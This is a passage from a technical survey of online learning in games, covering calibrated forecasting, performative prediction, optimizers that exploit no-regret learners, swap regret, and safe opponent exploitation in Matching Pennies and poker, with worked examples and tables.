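Every test's total gain is therefore at most about the regret of the algorithm that chose the tests. If the tests cover groups of cases as well as ranges of forecasts, the forecasts are also calibrated within each group, which is called multicalibration. K29 is a special case of this method. With other no-regret algorithms, the method also works when outcomes arrive late or the forecaster doesn't see all of them. Farina and Perdomo also prove that any efficient way to achieve multicalibration gives an efficient way to solve these inequalities.

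The strict form of calibration gets much harder as outcomes gain dimensions. When each outcome consists of d numbers, the total error in Farina and Perdomo's result after T rounds is of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)). This is T^(2/3) for one number and T^(11/12) for ten. With ten numbers, reducing the error per round tenfold takes a trillion times as many rounds.

Deterministic methods are still used for yes-or-no outcomes. *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (2026) describes an algorithm whose stake is a linear function of the forecast, so it can calculate exactly which forecast makes the stake zero. One part of the stake comes from a simple rule for predicting the forecaster's errors from the available information. The other part tests whether the errors depend on the forecast.

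### When forecasts and actions change the future

Public forecasts can influence what they predict. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting is therefore generally impossible, because people react to a forecast and may make it false. *Performative Prediction* (2023) shows that some forecast will still come true if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. The argument is the same as for the sceptic's root. Suppose f(p) is the chance of rain after a forecast of p. Then f(p) − p is at least zero at p = 0 and at most zero at p = 1, so if f is continuous, f(p) = p for some p.

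Defensive forecasting does not need this continuity if the forecaster may randomise. It already allows for an adversary that responds to the forecaster's behaviour, so people who react to forecasts can be treated as one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows how to convert any suitable online calibration algorithm into a single predictor that stays calibrated even though its forecasts change the outcomes. The predictor's calibration error shrinks at a rate of one over the square root of the number of observations.

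But Perdomo also proves that a perfectly calibrated predictor can be the worst one available. Suppose a bank fails with exactly the probability that a respected forecaster announces. Every forecast is then calibrated. A forecast of 0.5 has an expected quadratic loss of 0.25, the highest possible, while a forecast of 0 would keep the bank safe and have no loss. Yet no other constant forecast does better on the data that the forecast of 0.5 produces, because the probability of failure in that data is 0.5. Ordinary regret has the same limitation, since the alternatives are scored on a history that the learner's own moves produced.

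*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) suggests forecasting the result of each possible action separately. It gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. In this simplified model, an outbreak always occurs without distancing and never occurs with it. No single forecast can be correct, because the government's response makes the outcome contradict the forecast, as in Dawid's rule. But the forecaster can correctly say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it. The government then chooses distancing, and the forecast remains correct.

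Such forecasts are hard to learn because the learner can check only the forecast for the action it chose. It again has bandit feedback, so it has to explore. Against tit-for-tat, a learner that correctly forecast each of the opponent's moves and chose the best reply for that round would defect forever, even though its forecasts were perfectly calibrated. To discover that cooperation yields more reward, it would have to forecast the results of longer plans and follow those plans long enough to check the forecasts.

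## Opponents that know the learning algorithm

Fresh noise hides FPL's next move, but an opponent who knows the code and the game's rewards can still calculate how its moves will change the probabilities of the learner's later moves. An optimizer is an opponent that uses this knowledge to maximize its own reward. It aims to harm the learner only in games where one player's gain is the other's loss.

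The theory is simplest when each expert always recommends the same action, so choosing an expert means choosing an action. It is usually written in terms of rewards instead of losses.

### The Stackelberg value

Suppose the optimizer had to announce its mixed strategy (the probability of each of its moves) before a single round, and the learner then chose its best response. The Stackelberg value V is the most that the optimizer could earn on average in this way, if the learner broke ties in its favour:

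V = max of u_O(α, b) over all mixed strategies α and all best responses b to α,

where u_O(α, b) is the optimizer's expected reward. In Matching Pennies, if the optimizer earns 1 for a correct guess, V is 1/2, because the learner would take advantage of any announced bias. In the Prisoner's Dilemma V is 1, because the learner defects whatever the optimizer announces.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that an optimizer can secure almost V per round against any learner with low regret. The optimizer plays its Stackelberg strategy every round, adjusted slightly so that the intended response is strictly better for the learner than any other action. If every other action earns the learner at least 0.02 less per round, a learner with a total regret of R can choose other actions at most 50R times, a vanishing share of a long game. The proof assumes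 that the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some mix of the other actions always equals or beats.

The optimizer can do this without knowing which low-regret algorithm the learner uses. If it knows the algorithm, it may be able to earn more than V by changing its play over time.

### Learners that follow past totals

An algorithm is mean-based if it rarely plays an action whose total reward so far is far below another action's. More precisely, in a game of T rounds, whenever an action's total is more than γT below another's, the algorithm plays that action with probability at most γ, where γ goes to zero as T grows.

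FPL meets this definition with full feedback. With η = 1/√T, it follows an expert that is γT points behind with probability at most ½e^(−γ√T). If γ is (ln T)/√T, this probability is at most 1/(2T), which is well below γ. Hedge (also called multiplicative weights) and common versions of EXP3 are also mean-based. The concept comes from a 2018 paper by Mark Braverman and colleagues about selling to buyers who learn how to bid.

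Deng and colleagues show that in some games where the learner has three actions, an optimizer can earn more than V per round against every mean-based learner. When the learner has only two actions, an optimizer cannot do this against any low-regret learner.

### A game with three actions

In the following version of their game, each cell gives the optimizer's reward and then the learner's.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
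|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Optimizer plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the optimizer announced that it would play Bottom more than half the time, the learner would play Mid, and the optimizer would lose 2. If the optimizer plays Bottom at most half the time, its average reward is at most 0 whatever the learner plays, so V is 0.

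Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far, starting with Left. The optimizer plays Top for the first half and Bottom for the second.

| Rounds | Optimizer | Learner | Totals of Left, Mid and Right at the end | Optimizer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
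| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

In round 501, Mid becomes the learner's best response, but its total is 500 points below zero. After 50 bad rounds, the learner switches from Left to Right, whose total is still zero. Mid needs 500 rounds to catch up, and by then the game is over. The optimizer has earned 0.9 per round instead of 0.

The learner's total is 0, and no single action would have earned more over the whole game. Its regret is therefore zero, although it played the wrong action in every round of the second half.

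The noise in FPL makes little difference in a long game. With the same plan over a million rounds, and η set to minimise the regret bound, the optimizer averages about 0.88 by a rough calculation. In the original game, Left's reward of 0.1 shrinks as T grows, and the optimizer's average approaches 1. The optimizer needs to know roughly when the game ends, because the learner would switch to Mid if play continued.

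### The same plan against Follow or Explore

Deng and colleagues do not discuss FoE, so applying their result to it is an inference. Suppose FoE has three experts, one for each action, and each keeps control for one round at a time. FoE explores in a shrinking share of the rounds. Its noise is of order T^(3/4) and its estimation errors are at most of order T^(7/8)√ln T. Both grow more slowly than the gaps between the totals in the three-action game, which are proportional to T. In a long enough game, FoE should therefore behave like a mean-based learner and be exploitable by the same plan.

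The inference does not directly apply to the universal expert class. That class contains an expert that plays Mid if the learner's previous move was Right and otherwise copies that move. In the 1,000-round match, this expert would have earned about 450 points more than the learner. Once the expert has entered, FoE's regret bound prevents the optimizer from repeating this pattern for a fixed share of an endless game, though a more complicated plan might still work.

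### Swap regret

Swap regret compares the learner with a player who follows a fixed rule for replacing actions, such as "whenever I played Right, play Mid instead". If bₜ is the learner's action in round t and rₜ(b) is the reward of action b in that round,

swap regret = max over rules π of Σ [rₜ(π(bₜ)) − rₜ(bₜ)].

Ordinary regret allows only rules that replace every action with the same one. In the match above, ordinary regret is zero, but swap regret is 450, because playing Mid instead of Right would have earned 1 point in each of the last 450 rounds.

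A learner with low swap regret limits the optimizer to about V per round:

1. For each learner action b, take the rounds in which the learner played b. Let n be the number of these rounds, and α the mix of moves that the optimizer made in them.
2. If b is a best response to α, the optimizer earned at most V per round here, because V already covers the case in which it announces α and the learner answers with b.
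3. If some other action would have earned the learner g more per round, these rounds add ng to the swap regret. The optimizer's average can then exceed V by at most Cg, where C depends only on the game.
4. Summed over all the learner's actions, the optimizer's total is at most VT + C × (swap regret).

Step 3 works because linear inequalities define the mixes to which b is a best response, so a mix that slightly violates them is close to one that satisfies them. Deng and colleagues instead count the rounds with g > 0 and divide by the smallest positive g, which could shrink as the game gets longer.

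The proof also shows why a learner with only two actions is safe. Ordinary regret leaves out only the rule that exchanges the two actions. That rule's gain is the sum of the gains from "always play the first" and "always play the second", so low regret implies low swap regret.

In *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) prove a converse. If an algorithm with N actions can suffer a swap regret of R over T rounds, there is a game in which an optimizer earns VT + R/2 against it. This game depends on the algorithm and gives the optimizer 2^N actions. A learner with high swap regret may therefore be safe in one game, but not in all games.

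An optimizer can also exploit a learner that has low regret on every interval of the game. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, give the example of projected gradient ascent, which shifts its probabilities a little towards the better actions after each round. Its regret is of order √T on every interval. Yet in a game where each player has three actions, an optimizer that switches its action whenever the learner puts all its probability on one action earns about T/2, compared with a Stackelberg value of T/3.

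The cap limits the optimizer's reward but does not guarantee the learner a good one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a learner with low swap regret has to defect in almost every round, which holds the opponent to about 1 point a round. FoE with growing blocks learns to cooperate with tit-for-tat, and both players then earn about 3. Measured by swap regret, the learner gives up a point every round, and its opponent earns three times V, but both earn more than if both had defected.

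### Best responses to calibrated forecasts

A learner can achieve low swap regret by running a separate no-regret algorithm for each action and combining their recommendations, as Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour do. With N actions, the swap regret is then of order √(TN ln N). Foster and Vohra described another method in 1997, in which the learner makes calibrated probability forecasts of the optimizer's next move and plays the best response to each forecast.

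If the forecasts are calibrated, the optimizer's moves in the rounds with forecast f occur with the frequencies given by f. The learner plays a best response to f in those rounds, so no other fixed action would have earned more against the optimizer's actual moves. This holds for every forecast, so the swap regret is zero, or small if the forecasts are only approximately calibrated.

In the three-action game, the learner plays Left if the forecast probability of Bottom is below 1/11, Right if it is between 1/11 and 1/2, and Mid if it is above 1/2. For the learner to play Right in the last 450 rounds, the forecasts would have to stay at or below 1/2 while the optimizer played Bottom every time. The optimizer would then have played Bottom at least 225 more times than forecast. A calibrated forecaster can't accumulate such an error, so it would have raised its forecasts above 1/2, and the learner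 would have switched to Mid.

It is enough for the forecasts to be correct on average within each group of rounds that have the same response, and this game has three such groups. Fikioris and colleagues point out that being correct on average over the whole game is not enough, because errors on opposite sides of a threshold can cancel while the learner keeps choosing the wrong action.

The forecasts also have to be random, because an optimizer that can predict the learner's moves in Matching Pennies earns twice the Stackelberg value.

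### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, low ordinary regret is enough to limit the optimizer's reward. Let α be the optimizer's average mix of moves over the whole game and R the learner's regret. The learner earns at least as much as its best single response to α would have earned, minus R. The optimizer's reward is the negative of the learner's, so it is at most VT + R. The optimizer's 900 points in the three-action game didn't appear in the learner's regret because they didn't come from the learner. In a zero-sum game, the learner would have lost each of those points.

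The optimizer can still gain something within the regret bound. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, calculate how much it can gain from multiplicative weights over T rounds when rewards lie between −1 and 1. It gains at most (ln m)/η while the learner is still discovering which of its m actions are good, and at most ηT/2 because the learner can change its probabilities only once per round. With two actions, η = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, these limits are 69 and 50 points, or about 0.012 per round in total.

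According to *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026), an optimizer earns at least VT if it plays a best response to the learner's current probabilities in every round. This rule falls short of the best possible plan by no more than the learner's regret bound. But the possible gain above VT is no larger than that bound either, so the rule may collect little of it. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also construct sequences of moves that collect gains of order 1/η or ηT in suitable games against a family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights.

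### Learners with private information

In a Bayesian game, the learner receives private information, called the context, before each round. For example, a buyer knows how much an item is worth to it, while the seller knows only how likely each value is. The Bayesian Stackelberg value is what the seller could earn by announcing a strategy to a buyer who then responds as well as possible in every context.

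Mansour and colleagues show that running a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each context does not always protect the learner. In some games, an optimizer can still earn more than the Bayesian Stackelberg value by an amount proportional to T. The optimizer does not see the context, so it responds to the learner's whole plan, which specifies how the learner would act in every context.

Mansour and colleagues propose polytope swap regret, which applies the replacement rules to whole plans. The learner's behaviour can be described as a mixture of deterministic plans in many ways, and this measure uses the mixture with the lowest regret. If this regret grows more slowly than T, the optimizer earns at most about the Bayesian Stackelberg value per round. Mansour and colleagues conjecture that low polytope swap regret is also necessary for this limit, but prove only that a weaker condition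 is. Fikioris and colleagues report that a 2025 paper by Arunachaleswaran and others gives an exact characterisation for a broader class of games, using a related measure, profile swap regret.

With N actions and C contexts there are N^C deterministic plans, and the regret bound grows with their number. Three actions and ten contexts give 59,049 plans. After a million rounds the bound is around 800,000 points, ignoring a constant factor, so it is of little use unless the game is much longer.

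### Deceiving a learner that counts past moves

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies learners whose behaviour depends only on how often the opponent has made each move. It compares this opponent, the optimizer, to a pool shark who plays badly until someone agrees to play for money. The deception bonus is what the optimizer's best sequence of moves earns minus VT, the amount it would earn by announcing a fixed mixed strategy and keeping to it.

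They measured the bonus against a learner that follows the leader without noise, in random games with rewards drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They repeated each experiment 500 times. The average bonus was consistently low in general games and much larger in zero-sum games, where it also increased with the number of actions. When each player had three actions, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

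This doesn't conflict with the limit for zero-sum games, because following the leader without noise doesn't guarantee low regret. The optimizer knows the learner's exact move in advance and can often find a profitable reply. The experiments therefore don't estimate what an optimizer could gain against FPL or multiplicative weights. They do suggest that large gains from deception are uncommon in general games, even against a completely predictable learner.

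An optimizer may not need to know the learner's exact rule. Ahmadi and colleagues describe a method for an optimizer that knows only a list of F possible rules, each of which depends on the last m moves. The optimizer treats each rule as an arm of a slot machine and tries the best plan against it. With rewards between 0 and 1, it earns at least half of the best possible total, minus an amount of order √(FmT) + m. The method assumes that the optimizer has a neutral move, worth nothing to either player, which it can repeat to clear the learner's memory.

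### How hard it is to find the best plan

The optimizer can treat a mean-based learner's totals as a point in space. Each of the optimizer's moves pushes the point in a known direction, and the region the point is in determines the learner's action. In the three-action game, the optimizer pushes the point deep into the region for Left and then steers it through the region for Right. Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the best path in general.

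Assos and colleagues gave the first evidence that this is hard. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the optimizer's best total against a learner that follows the leader. But their proof shows only that it is hard to distinguish totals that differ by one point, and the learner in it has no regret guarantee. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman later proved that the shortfall against multiplicative weights can be proportional to T.

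Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extend this to a wide range of mean-based learners. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time optimizer can guarantee a total within cT of the best plan, for some constant c > 0. This holds even if the optimizer may randomise while the best plan may not. The theorem has several conditions:

- The learner's probabilities depend on past rewards in a fixed, known way, as they do for FPL with full feedback.
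- The gap γT in the definition of a mean-based learner grows more slowly than some power of T below 1.
- The game isn't zero-sum, and the number of actions may grow with T.

In the proof, each point of a network corresponds to a group of moves. The optimizer has to make a point attractive to the learner before collecting rewards from it. If it does this for two connected points, other actions become more attractive and the learner switches to them. The best plan therefore requires a large set of points, no two of which are connected, and finding even a rough approximation to the largest such set is NP-hard.

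Planning against a learner can be hard even in games close to zero-sum. Overman (2026), in *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games*, considers games in which the two players' reward tables add up to a table of rank one (a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers). A polynomial-time algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium of such a game, but approximating the best total reward against a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights is NP-hard.

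These results offer a learner little protection in practice because they concern the best plan in the worst case. An optimizer only has to find a plan that earns more than V, and in the three-action game, switching once from Top to Bottom is enough. Overman proves that, in his continuous-time setting, every rank-one game with two actions per player has an optimal plan with at most one switch.

Small games are easy to solve exactly. Ahmadi and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds the optimizer's best sequence of moves against any learner that counts past moves. If the optimizer has two moves, the learner has three and the game lasts 10,000 rounds, the algorithm needs around a billion steps, a modest amount of work for an ordinary computer. However, the number of steps grows quickly with the number of moves. Some games also require long preparation. In one example, an optimizer with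 five moves has to play its moves in exactly the right proportions for 12,900 rounds before it can earn anything.

Hardness might therefore limit what an optimizer can extract in a large, complicated game. But a learner cannot determine whether its game is one of the hard ones, whereas it can efficiently achieve low swap regret in every ordinary two-player game.

### Several learners

An optimizer facing several learners cannot be sure of getting even its Stackelberg value. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) describes a game in which two learners each earn 1 if they coordinate on either of two pairs of moves, while the optimizer earns 1 from the first pair and 0 from the second. The Stackelberg value is based on the first pair, but the learners may settle on the second and still have no regret. In another example, the learners repeat a cycle of three pairs and the optimizer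 loses 1/3 per round, although even a pessimistic version of its Stackelberg value is 0. The optimizer can secure only a lower value that allows for such coordinated patterns.

The defence also becomes harder. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of sellers on an online marketplace whose owner acts as the optimizer. The sellers are jointly non-manipulable if the owner cannot gain significantly by changing its strategy over time. Low swap regret for each seller does not guarantee this. Sellers who shared secret random numbers could act as a single learner, but competitors may not trust each other enough to do so, and regulators often restrict what they may share.

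Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that achieve low swap regret for each learner and joint non-manipulability. The learners must know one another's rewards and all follow the protocol, but they don't need to know what the optimizer wants. They must also compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, and no efficient general method for doing this is known. Collina and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable, because any efficient way to combine low regret with joint non-manipulability would give an efficient randomised method for computing Nash equilibria.

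### Budgets

A learner with a budget can't guarantee low regret against every sequence of moves. Suppose a bidder in a game of T rounds can afford to buy in half of them. Each purchase in the first half of the game is worth 0.5, and each purchase in the second half will be worth either 1 or nothing. The bidder should save its budget if later purchases will be worth 1 and spend it early if they will be worth nothing, but it has to choose before it knows which. However it divides its budget, it falls short of the best spending plan in hindsight by at least T/8 in one of the two cases.

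Such a learner can still avoid manipulation. Fikioris and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that prevents any optimizer from earning more than the budgeted Stackelberg value plus an amount of order √T over the whole game. If the optimizer has no budget, this value is what it could earn by announcing a fixed strategy to a learner that responds as well as the learner's budget allows. An optimizer with a budget may do better by announcing two phases, such as heavy spending followed by light spending, so its value allows for two phases. If the optimizer plays a fixed mixed strategy on each of a few intervals, the learner also has regret of order √T on every interval. The learner must see the reward and cost of all its own actions after each round, and it must have an action that costs nothing.

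The algorithm again responds to calibrated forecasts, but the best response within a budget is often a mixture of two actions, such as bidding high in 30% of rounds and low in the rest. The forecasts must therefore be calibrated separately for each mixture. They also need a second kind of calibration that gives more weight to errors about costs when the budget is tight. Without it, a learner might overestimate the cost of a good action forever and never try it, even though no optimizer could exploit its behaviour.

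## Exploiting a weak opponent without becoming exploitable

In a zero-sum game, a learner can fall back on its minimax strategy, which requires no learning and keeps its expected loss at or below the value of the game whatever the opponent does. In Matching Pennies, this strategy is to flip a fair coin each round, and the value is a loss of half a point per round. But a learner that plays this way can't take advantage of an opponent who always guesses tails.

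Suppose the learner detects that its opponent usually guesses tails, so it starts to show heads 60% of the time. Its expected loss is then 0.4 when the opponent guesses tails and 0.6 when the opponent guesses heads. An opponent can induce this shift deliberately by guessing tails for 100 rounds while the learner is still tossing a fair coin. This doesn't reduce the opponent's expected gain, because every guess does equally well against a fair coin. Once the learner shifts towards heads, the opponent guesses heads and gains an average of 0.1 more per round than the game's value of 0.5, until the learner detects the change.

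That 0.1 is the exploitability of the learner's strategy, which is the strategy's expected loss against the opponent's best reply minus the value of the game. A minimax strategy has an exploitability of 0, and "always heads" has 0.5.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015), first presented in 2012, shows that an algorithm can exploit an opponent without putting the value of the game at risk, which disproves an earlier conjecture by Ganzfried and Sandholm themselves. Their method relies on gifts. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines an opponent's strategy as a gift if the learner has an equilibrium strategy to which it is not a best response. In a zero-sum game, the learner's equilibrium strategies are its minimax strategies, so a gift is a mistake that lowers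 the opponent's expected payoff even if the learner plays safe.

The simplest of their algorithms is to risk what you've won in expectation. The learner keeps a balance k, which starts at 0, and a model of the opponent. In each round it does the following:

1. Among all strategies with an exploitability of at most k, play the one that does best against the model.
2. Observe the opponent's move and calculate the expected loss of this strategy against it.
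3. Add the value of the game to k and subtract that expected loss.

The balance can never become negative, because a strategy with exploitability at most k loses at most k more than the value. After T rounds, the balance equals T times the value minus the learner's total expected loss. Since the balance is at least zero, the total expected loss is at most T times the value, which is what the minimax strategy guarantees. This holds after every round, against any opponent, however bad the model is.

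Matching Pennies needs an extra move to illustrate the rule. Suppose the opponent may also pass, in which case the learner loses 0.3 whatever it shows. The value of the game is still an expected loss of 0.5 for the learner, so each pass is a gift of 0.2 when the learner shows heads or tails with equal probability. The learner models the opponent as guessing tails whenever it guesses, and never revises this model.

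| Round | Balance before | Chance of heads | Opponent | Expected loss | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | Passes | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 70% | Guesses tails | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 90% | Guesses tails | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 100% | Guesses heads | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 80% | Guesses heads | 0.8 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 50% | Guesses heads | 0.5 | 0 |

The opponent stops guessing tails in round 4, but the learner's model keeps predicting tails. The total expected loss is still only 3.0, which is six times the value of the game. If the opponent had kept guessing tails, the total would have been 0.7. A single gift is enough for the learner to start exploiting the opponent, because it can then also risk what it wins by doing so.

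The balance has to record expected losses, not actual ones. Suppose a learner tosses a fair coin in the first of two rounds of ordinary Matching Pennies. If it wins, it risks that gain by playing heads in the second round, which an opponent who guesses heads is certain to win. If it loses, it tosses the coin again. Its expected loss over the two rounds is 1.25, compared with 1 if it tossed the coin both times.

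Another of their algorithms plays an equilibrium strategy until the balance covers the full risk of a best response to the model. In the example, "always heads" needs a balance of 0.5, so the learner would toss a fair coin until the opponent had passed three times.

### Why Matching Pennies has no gifts

In ordinary Matching Pennies, the learner's only minimax strategy is to flip a fair coin, and both of the opponent's moves do equally well against it. The opponent can't make a mistake that lowers its expected payoff, so the balance always stays at zero.

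A cleverer algorithm wouldn't help. Suppose a learner shows heads with probability 0.6 after some possible history. Consider an opponent who guesses heads after that history and guesses by fair coin toss in every other round. The learner loses 0.6 points on average in the round after that history and half a point on average in every other round, so its expected total loss is above the value of the game. Any departure from the fair coin, however small or well founded, fails against some opponent of this kind. The same argument works for Rock, Paper, Scissors.

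Poker does have gifts, such as calling a bet with the Jack in Kuhn poker. The game has only a Jack, a Queen and a King, each player gets one card, and the higher card wins if nobody folds, so a player who calls with the Jack can't win. Jeary and Turrini report that safe exploitation has worked in small games like this. But the algorithms for it require at least one exact equilibrium strategy, and nobody can compute one for a game as large as two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, which has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Libratus, the program that defeated top professionals at this game, used an approximation.

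Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the value of the game with the worst-case result of the learner's own approximate strategy. Suppose a learner in Matching Pennies uses a coin that lands heads 52% of the time. In the worst case, it loses an average of 0.52 per round. If the opponent guesses tails, the learner loses only 0.48 on average, so the guess now counts as a gift of 0.04. The learner can exploit the opponent again, but its guarantee is weaker, because it now allows an average loss of 0.52 per round. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, likewise argue that the traditional standard is too strict, because strategies in large games are exploitable anyway. They require only that exploiting an opponent add no risk beyond that of the original strategy.

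### Trading safety for profit in poker

A learner that accepts some risk of being exploited should get as much as possible in return. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) proposes a method for this called the restricted Nash response. The learner computes an equilibrium of a modified game in which the opponent must follow the learner's model of it with probability p on each hand and may otherwise play as it likes. The learner then plays its own strategy from that equilibrium. With p = 0 this is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and with p = 1 it is a best response to the model.

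Johanson and colleagues prove that the resulting strategy does at least as well against the model as any other strategy that is no more exploitable. In the modified game, the free part of the opponent's play does as much damage as possible to the learner's strategy. A strategy that was no more exploitable and did better against the model would therefore also do better in the modified game, which is impossible because the learner is already playing a best response there.

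In Matching Pennies the choice is almost all or nothing. If the model guesses tails 60% of the time, the learner should toss a fair coin when p is below 5/6 and always show heads when p is above it. In poker the trade-off is much more gradual. Johanson and colleagues tested it on programs for two-player limit Texas Hold'em, measuring winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who folds every hand loses 750.

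They first built approximate best responses, typically from five million observed hands of each program. They then computed restricted Nash responses with an exploitability of about 100 in the simplified game used for the calculations. Each average below covers the same eight opponents, including a near-equilibrium program.

| Target program | Best response: against target | Best response: average | Restricted response: against target | Restricted response: average | Near-equilibrium program: against target |
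|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 | 36 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 | 41 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 | 68 |

The best responses win heavily against their targets but usually lose to other opponents. The restricted responses keep between a quarter and nearly all of those winnings and avoid most of the losses. For PsOpti4 and A80, the curves of profit against exploitability show that a learner can become far less exploitable before it loses much profit.

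The averages make the restricted responses look somewhat better than they are, because each includes the opponent that the response was built to beat. Without A60, the restricted response to A60 averages about 7 instead of 78, while the near-equilibrium program averages about 51 against the same seven opponents (including a result of zero against itself). So a wrong model still reduces winnings, but far less than with the best response to A60, which loses an average of 472 to these seven.

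Johanson and colleagues also used four of these responses as experts, with a bandit algorithm choosing among them in matches of 1,000 hands. Two of the opponents were programs that none of the experts had been built to beat. The restricted responses won more against these two than the near-equilibrium program did, while a similar set of best responses did poorly. The programs date from 2006 and 2007, so the numbers are of historical interest, but they show that a best response can do poorly against opponents it wasn't built to beat.

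Exploitability is measured per hand, so a learner that kept playing a strategy with an exploitability of 100 against an opponent who had worked it out could end up 1,000 small bets below the game's value after 10,000 hands.

### A stake of one point for the whole game

A learner can instead limit the total it risks. In 2004, Peter McCracken and Michael Bowling proposed that the learner keep a balance of its expected winnings and add a small allowance each round, such as 1/t in round t. By the same bookkeeping as before, the learner's expected loss can then exceed the minimax guarantee by at most the sum of the allowances, which for 1/t is about 10 points after 10,000 rounds. The excess per round goes to zero, but the total keeps growing. Jeary and Turrini object that the safety proof covers only the limit of an infinitely long game.

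Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, keep the expected excess to at most one point in total, however long the game. They do so with bandit feedback, and their learner still has regret of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors, compared with the best fixed strategy. Their method adapts Phased Aggression, an algorithm for full feedback from 2008:

1. Mix two strategies, giving a weight of α to an ordinary no-regret algorithm and the rest to the minimax strategy.
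2. Start with α = 1/R, where R is a bound on the no-regret algorithm's regret.
3. When some strategy appears to have beaten the minimax strategy by more than 2R since the last restart, double α (up to 1) and restart the no-regret algorithm.

In a phase with weight α, the learner can fall at most αR points behind the minimax strategy. This limit is 1 point in the first phase and doubles with each new phase. A phase ends only when the learner has gained at least as much as it risked, so by the time it risks 8 points, it has already gained at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. These figures are estimated from the observed losses, but they are correct on average, so the learner's expected deficit never exceeds one point. In effect, this is Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule with a starting credit of one point, which makes exploitation possible even in a game without gifts.

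The learner starts very cautiously. In Matching Pennies over 10,000 rounds, R is about 235, so the no-regret algorithm begins with a weight of 0.4%. Against an opponent who always guesses tails, each phase lasts around 940 rounds, and the learner needs eight phases, or about three quarters of the game, to raise that weight to 100%. In a game of a million rounds, this takes about 11% of the game.

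With bandit feedback, the minimax strategy must play every action with some positive probability. If it always played the same action, the learner could hardly ever try the others without exceeding its stake, and might never discover that one of them was better. When the strategy gives some actions probability zero, the learner can stay safe by ignoring them, but it forgoes any profit that only those actions would bring. Müller and colleagues also prove that if the minimax strategy plays some action with probability only δ, a learner with a constant stake can't in general keep its regret below the order of √(T/δ). Guarantees of this kind were already known for full feedback, and Müller and colleagues credit Hutter and Poland's paper on FPL with one of the first.

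Müller and colleagues tested their algorithm in Kuhn poker, repeating each 1,000-round match five times. Neither it nor the minimax strategy lost money to the other players, while an ordinary no-regret algorithm lost to both. Against an opponent who always bluffed with a Jack, the minimax strategy won nothing extra. The new algorithm at first did no better, then began to exploit the opponent almost as well as possible. Against an opponent who played at random in a fifth of the rounds, the new algorithm did only slightly better than minimax.

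The safety guarantee holds against any opponent, but the guarantee of gain applies only against an opponent whose sequence of strategies is fixed in advance. An adaptive opponent could return to minimax play as soon as the learner began to exploit it. Müller and colleagues leave open how much a learner can gain from such opponents in zero-sum games.

### A safe strategy among the experts

An experts algorithm can include the fallback as one of its experts. The Strategic Experts Algorithm (SEA) of de Farias and Megiddo then secures at least the minimax value in the long run, without keeping a balance or modelling the opponent, but it can take many rounds to reach that value.

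Suppose SEA has two experts for Matching Pennies, one that always plays heads and one that tosses a fair coin. The coin-tossing expert loses its first trial, which lasts one round, and "always heads" wins its own. From then on the opponent guesses heads every time. The average reward of "always heads" falls towards zero but stays above the coin-tossing expert's, so SEA tries the coin again only when it explores. There is about a 15% chance that SEA hasn't retried the coin by block 100, in which case it has lost nearly 5,000 rounds in a row. The theorem still holds, because SEA will eventually return to the coin.

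FPL with full feedback has a limit on its expected loss for every finite horizon, but that limit is above the value of the game. The table compares expected losses in Matching Pennies over 10,000 rounds.

| Learner | Limit against any opponent | Against an opponent who always guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Müller and colleagues' algorithm | 5,001 | About 3,600, by a rough calculation |
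| FPL with full feedback | 5,167 | At most 167 |

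## What the defence costs in ordinary performance

With full feedback, the defence adds very little loss. Suppose one expert loses 0.25 points in every round and another loses 0.75. FPL's noise makes it follow the worse expert about 12 times in total, however long the game lasts. This adds about 6 points to its loss, and the learner is still protected against an opponent who has read its code.

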